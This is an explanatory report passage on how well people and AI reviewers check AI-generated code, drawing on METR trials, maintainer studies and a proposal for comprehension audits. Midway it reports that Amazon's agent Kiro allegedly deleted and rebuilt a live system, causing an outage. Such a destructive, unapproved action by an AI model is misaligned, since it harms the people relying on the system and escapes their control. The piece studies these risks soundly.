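Few studies measure how much reviewers catch, though this matters as much as how fast they read. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of popular Python projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. Maintainers decide what enters a project, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

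Roughly half of the changes that had passed automatic tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for inconsistency between reviewers. Some had only stylistic problems, but reviewers found that others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug, functional faults that the tests had missed.

METR measured how consistent reviewers are by having maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected changes were probably close, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Still, two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same code.

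The study used models from 2024 and 2025 and did not let them respond to comments. The human-written fixes averaged only about 17 lines, and reviewers may well catch a smaller share of the faults in a change of several thousand lines.

LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes a class taught by Christian Kästner at Carnegie Mellon University in which students did much worse. They had to fix a security weakness in an AI agent. A coding assistant proposed a two-step confirmation procedure that sounded convincing but did not work, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. Professionals would probably do better, but if they also caught only a fifth of defects, finding none in a sample of 300 functions would be consistent with as many as 1,500 defective functions, as in the third row of the table above.

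In a survey of more than 1,100 developers reported by LeadDev, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to a project. The survey came from Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and benefits from such findings. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, New Relic reports that operations engineers spend up to a third of their week repairing AI-generated code. New Relic sells software for monitoring running programs. Both findings rely on people's own estimates.

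In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed the records of leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that people were writing fewer review comments per line of code. Some of this fall may be harmless, because automatic tools now make many simple comments that people used to make. But the amount of code rose over the same period, and reviewers' attention is unlikely to have kept pace.

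### METR's trials of developer speed

The time spent checking AI-generated code can cancel out the time saved by generating it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that tested whether AI tools saved time overall. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

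The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for replies. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so some of that time went into obtaining code they then discarded.

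Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add, and the projects had strict standards. Someone starting a small program in an unfamiliar language could have gained a lot from the same tools.

Later models appear to have changed the result. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

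| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Tasks were also harder to time because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

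METR's progress report for the same month (METR, 2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially, though METR cannot tell by how much. A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

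That pilot compares two models and does not measure the benefit of using AI. Its task also suits agents unusually well, since timing a program is enough to tell whether it has become faster. The gain could be much smaller for work that a person has to check by reading.

People's own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. They may be much faster, but the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

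### AI reviewers

One way to save human attention is to have another model read the code. Models will read things that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Some of the AI reviewers had analysed the papers' code. One scientist wrote that a human referee would not have done so, and that the fault one model reported would make the paper's core data wrong.

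Confirming such a finding can take as much work as making it. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer was probably right but had not read all of the code and could not rule out that the supposedly missing check was elsewhere. A third used Claude Code to verify a model's claim. Because one AI system was checking another, the scientist's agreement added less independent evidence than it seemed to.

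*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that ordinary software projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. Developers may ignore correct suggestions that seem unimportant, so these rates do not measure accuracy. Code grew more in length and complexity after developers accepted AI suggestions than after they accepted human ones. Similarly, the MHCflurry team's agents added unnecessary code in response to each other's reviews.

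More than 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand a change, discussed how to test it and shared knowledge about the project. A team that leaves all review to agents may find as many bugs as before but lose much of its understanding of the program.

**False alarms.** An AI reviewer can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. Take the program with 30,000 functions again, and suppose 300 are defective. Assume that the reviewer flags 87% of the defective functions, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected known errors in formal statements, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

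- defective functions flagged: 0.87 × 300 = 261
- sound functions flagged: 0.05 × 29,700 = 1,485

Only 15% of the warnings are correct, but they reduce the number of functions a person has to read from 30,000 to 1,746, and the reading time from 7,500 hours to about 440. Reading 1,746 functions chosen at random would find only about 17 of the 300 defects.

This is a large saving, but it doesn't guarantee that every defect is found. The reviewer misses 39 of the 300 defects, and a person tired by false alarms may dismiss real ones. If people recognise only half of the 261 correctly flagged defects, they will confirm about 130.

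A second reviewer helps only by catching defects the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of 100 defects. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 25 defects remain, but if they miss the same defects, 50 remain, as many as after one review.

Claude Code and Codex caught different errors in MHCflurry, which is the best direct evidence from the scientific rewrites that a second agent can find errors the first misses. The developers did not count the errors, so nobody can work out how much the second agent added. Two copies of one model probably miss more of the same errors than models from different companies do, but one copy can still catch another's mistake. During the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample.

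The overlap is more serious when the writer and the reviewer start from the same mistaken specification. In the bayesm extension, a fixed number replaced an adaptive rule, and a reviewer without the original package would have seen a working program with a reasonable-looking setting. Giving an AI reviewer an independent reference may therefore help more than adding another reviewer.

### How maintainers and mathematicians have responded

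Many projects require a second person to approve a change before it enters the main version. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, an essay by an open-source maintainer, asks what this rule means if a model writes a change and the maintainer approves it, or the reverse. Both cases technically satisfy the rule. The maintainer is more concerned about human contributors, whose carefully prepared changes are still waiting for an answer.

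Some projects report that low-quality AI submissions are using up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. A poor submission can take a maintainer an hour to reject, although sending it takes almost no effort. If a project receives 100 such submissions a month and each takes 20 minutes to reject, its maintainers spend about 33 hours on them, nearly a full working week.

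Maintainers may also be less willing to review code than before. Scientific American describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicating that open-source developers with AI tools shift their time from managing projects, including reviewing other people's contributions, to writing code. This makes sense for each developer, since an agent can now provide the help that once came from volunteers, but it means less reviewing gets done as the need for it grows.

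Developers of established scientific programs have responded differently to rewrites. Simon Andrews, who wrote the quality-control program FastQC, did not want a Rust version to replace it, so Ewels moved the improvements into the original Java program, which became three times as fast, the same speedup as the rewrite. By contrast, Felix Krueger led the rewrite of his own program, Trim Galore. Ewels has published principles for AI-assisted rewrites, which some other developers have begun to cite.

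Improvements to an existing program are easier to audit than a complete rewrite, because the maintainer already knows the code and can review a small change, whereas everyone has to learn the new code in a rewrite. Li and colleagues warn that easy rewrites could divide users and reviewers among many similar programs, so that nobody checks any one of them well enough to rely on it.

Timothy Chow pointed out that the average mathematics referee cannot easily compare a Lean statement with the paper. A journal could ask for two referees, one who knows the subject and one who knows Lean, but this would increase demand for a small group of experts.

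Some mathematical institutions already have rules that limit what they accept. Mathlib requires contributors to understand their AI-written code, which in effect limits new code to what people can learn. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules give mathematicians at least two years to accept or reject a proof. Both rules leave decisions to people, even though this causes delay.

### Who is responsible for unread code

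Somebody has to answer for the code when it enters use, and somebody has to maintain it afterwards. On maintenance, Ferguson's rule for his own projects is not to build something unless he is prepared to support it, with or without agents.

The developers of the scientific rewrites handled maintenance differently. MHCflurry's own team released the new version and remained responsible for it. STAR no longer had an active maintainer, and the scverse consortium, a group that maintains biology software, took on its rewrite, rustar-aligner, so that it would not depend on one person. The team that rewrote bayesm kept its version separate to avoid burdening the original author, Peter Rossi, with unfamiliar code, so the new package needed its own maintainers.

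Taking over code that nobody has read is harder than taking over a colleague's work. LeadDev reports that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, calls this problem *verification debt*. People come to understand code as they write it, but when a model writes it, they have to build that understanding during review. If they skip the review, they still have to understand the code when the program fails, and by then they may be in a hurry.

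According to LeadDev, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system, which put a billing tool out of service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, while insiders blamed the agent's decision. Either way, people had given the agent the power to delete the system, and they can be held to account for doing so.

Some researchers at the leading AI companies now read little code themselves. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who reported the Lean kernel faults described earlier, is quoted by Bodkin and colleagues as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, and that whoever directed the work and accepted its results should answer for all of it, however much an AI wrote.

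To enforce this, they propose *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and questions the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI. They must understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but do not have to explain things that nobody in the field understands, such as why a neural network gives a particular answer. If they fail, development of that work stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions, including withdrawing releases that depend on the work.

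This kind of audit samples people's understanding instead of code, so its cost depends on the number of projects, not the number of lines. The sampling formula still applies. If auditors chose 60 projects at random and every team passed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all teams would fail. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to pick important work, which is a better use of their time, but the results can't be generalized to the rest. A team can also understand its design perfectly and still overlook a `>=` that should be a `>`.
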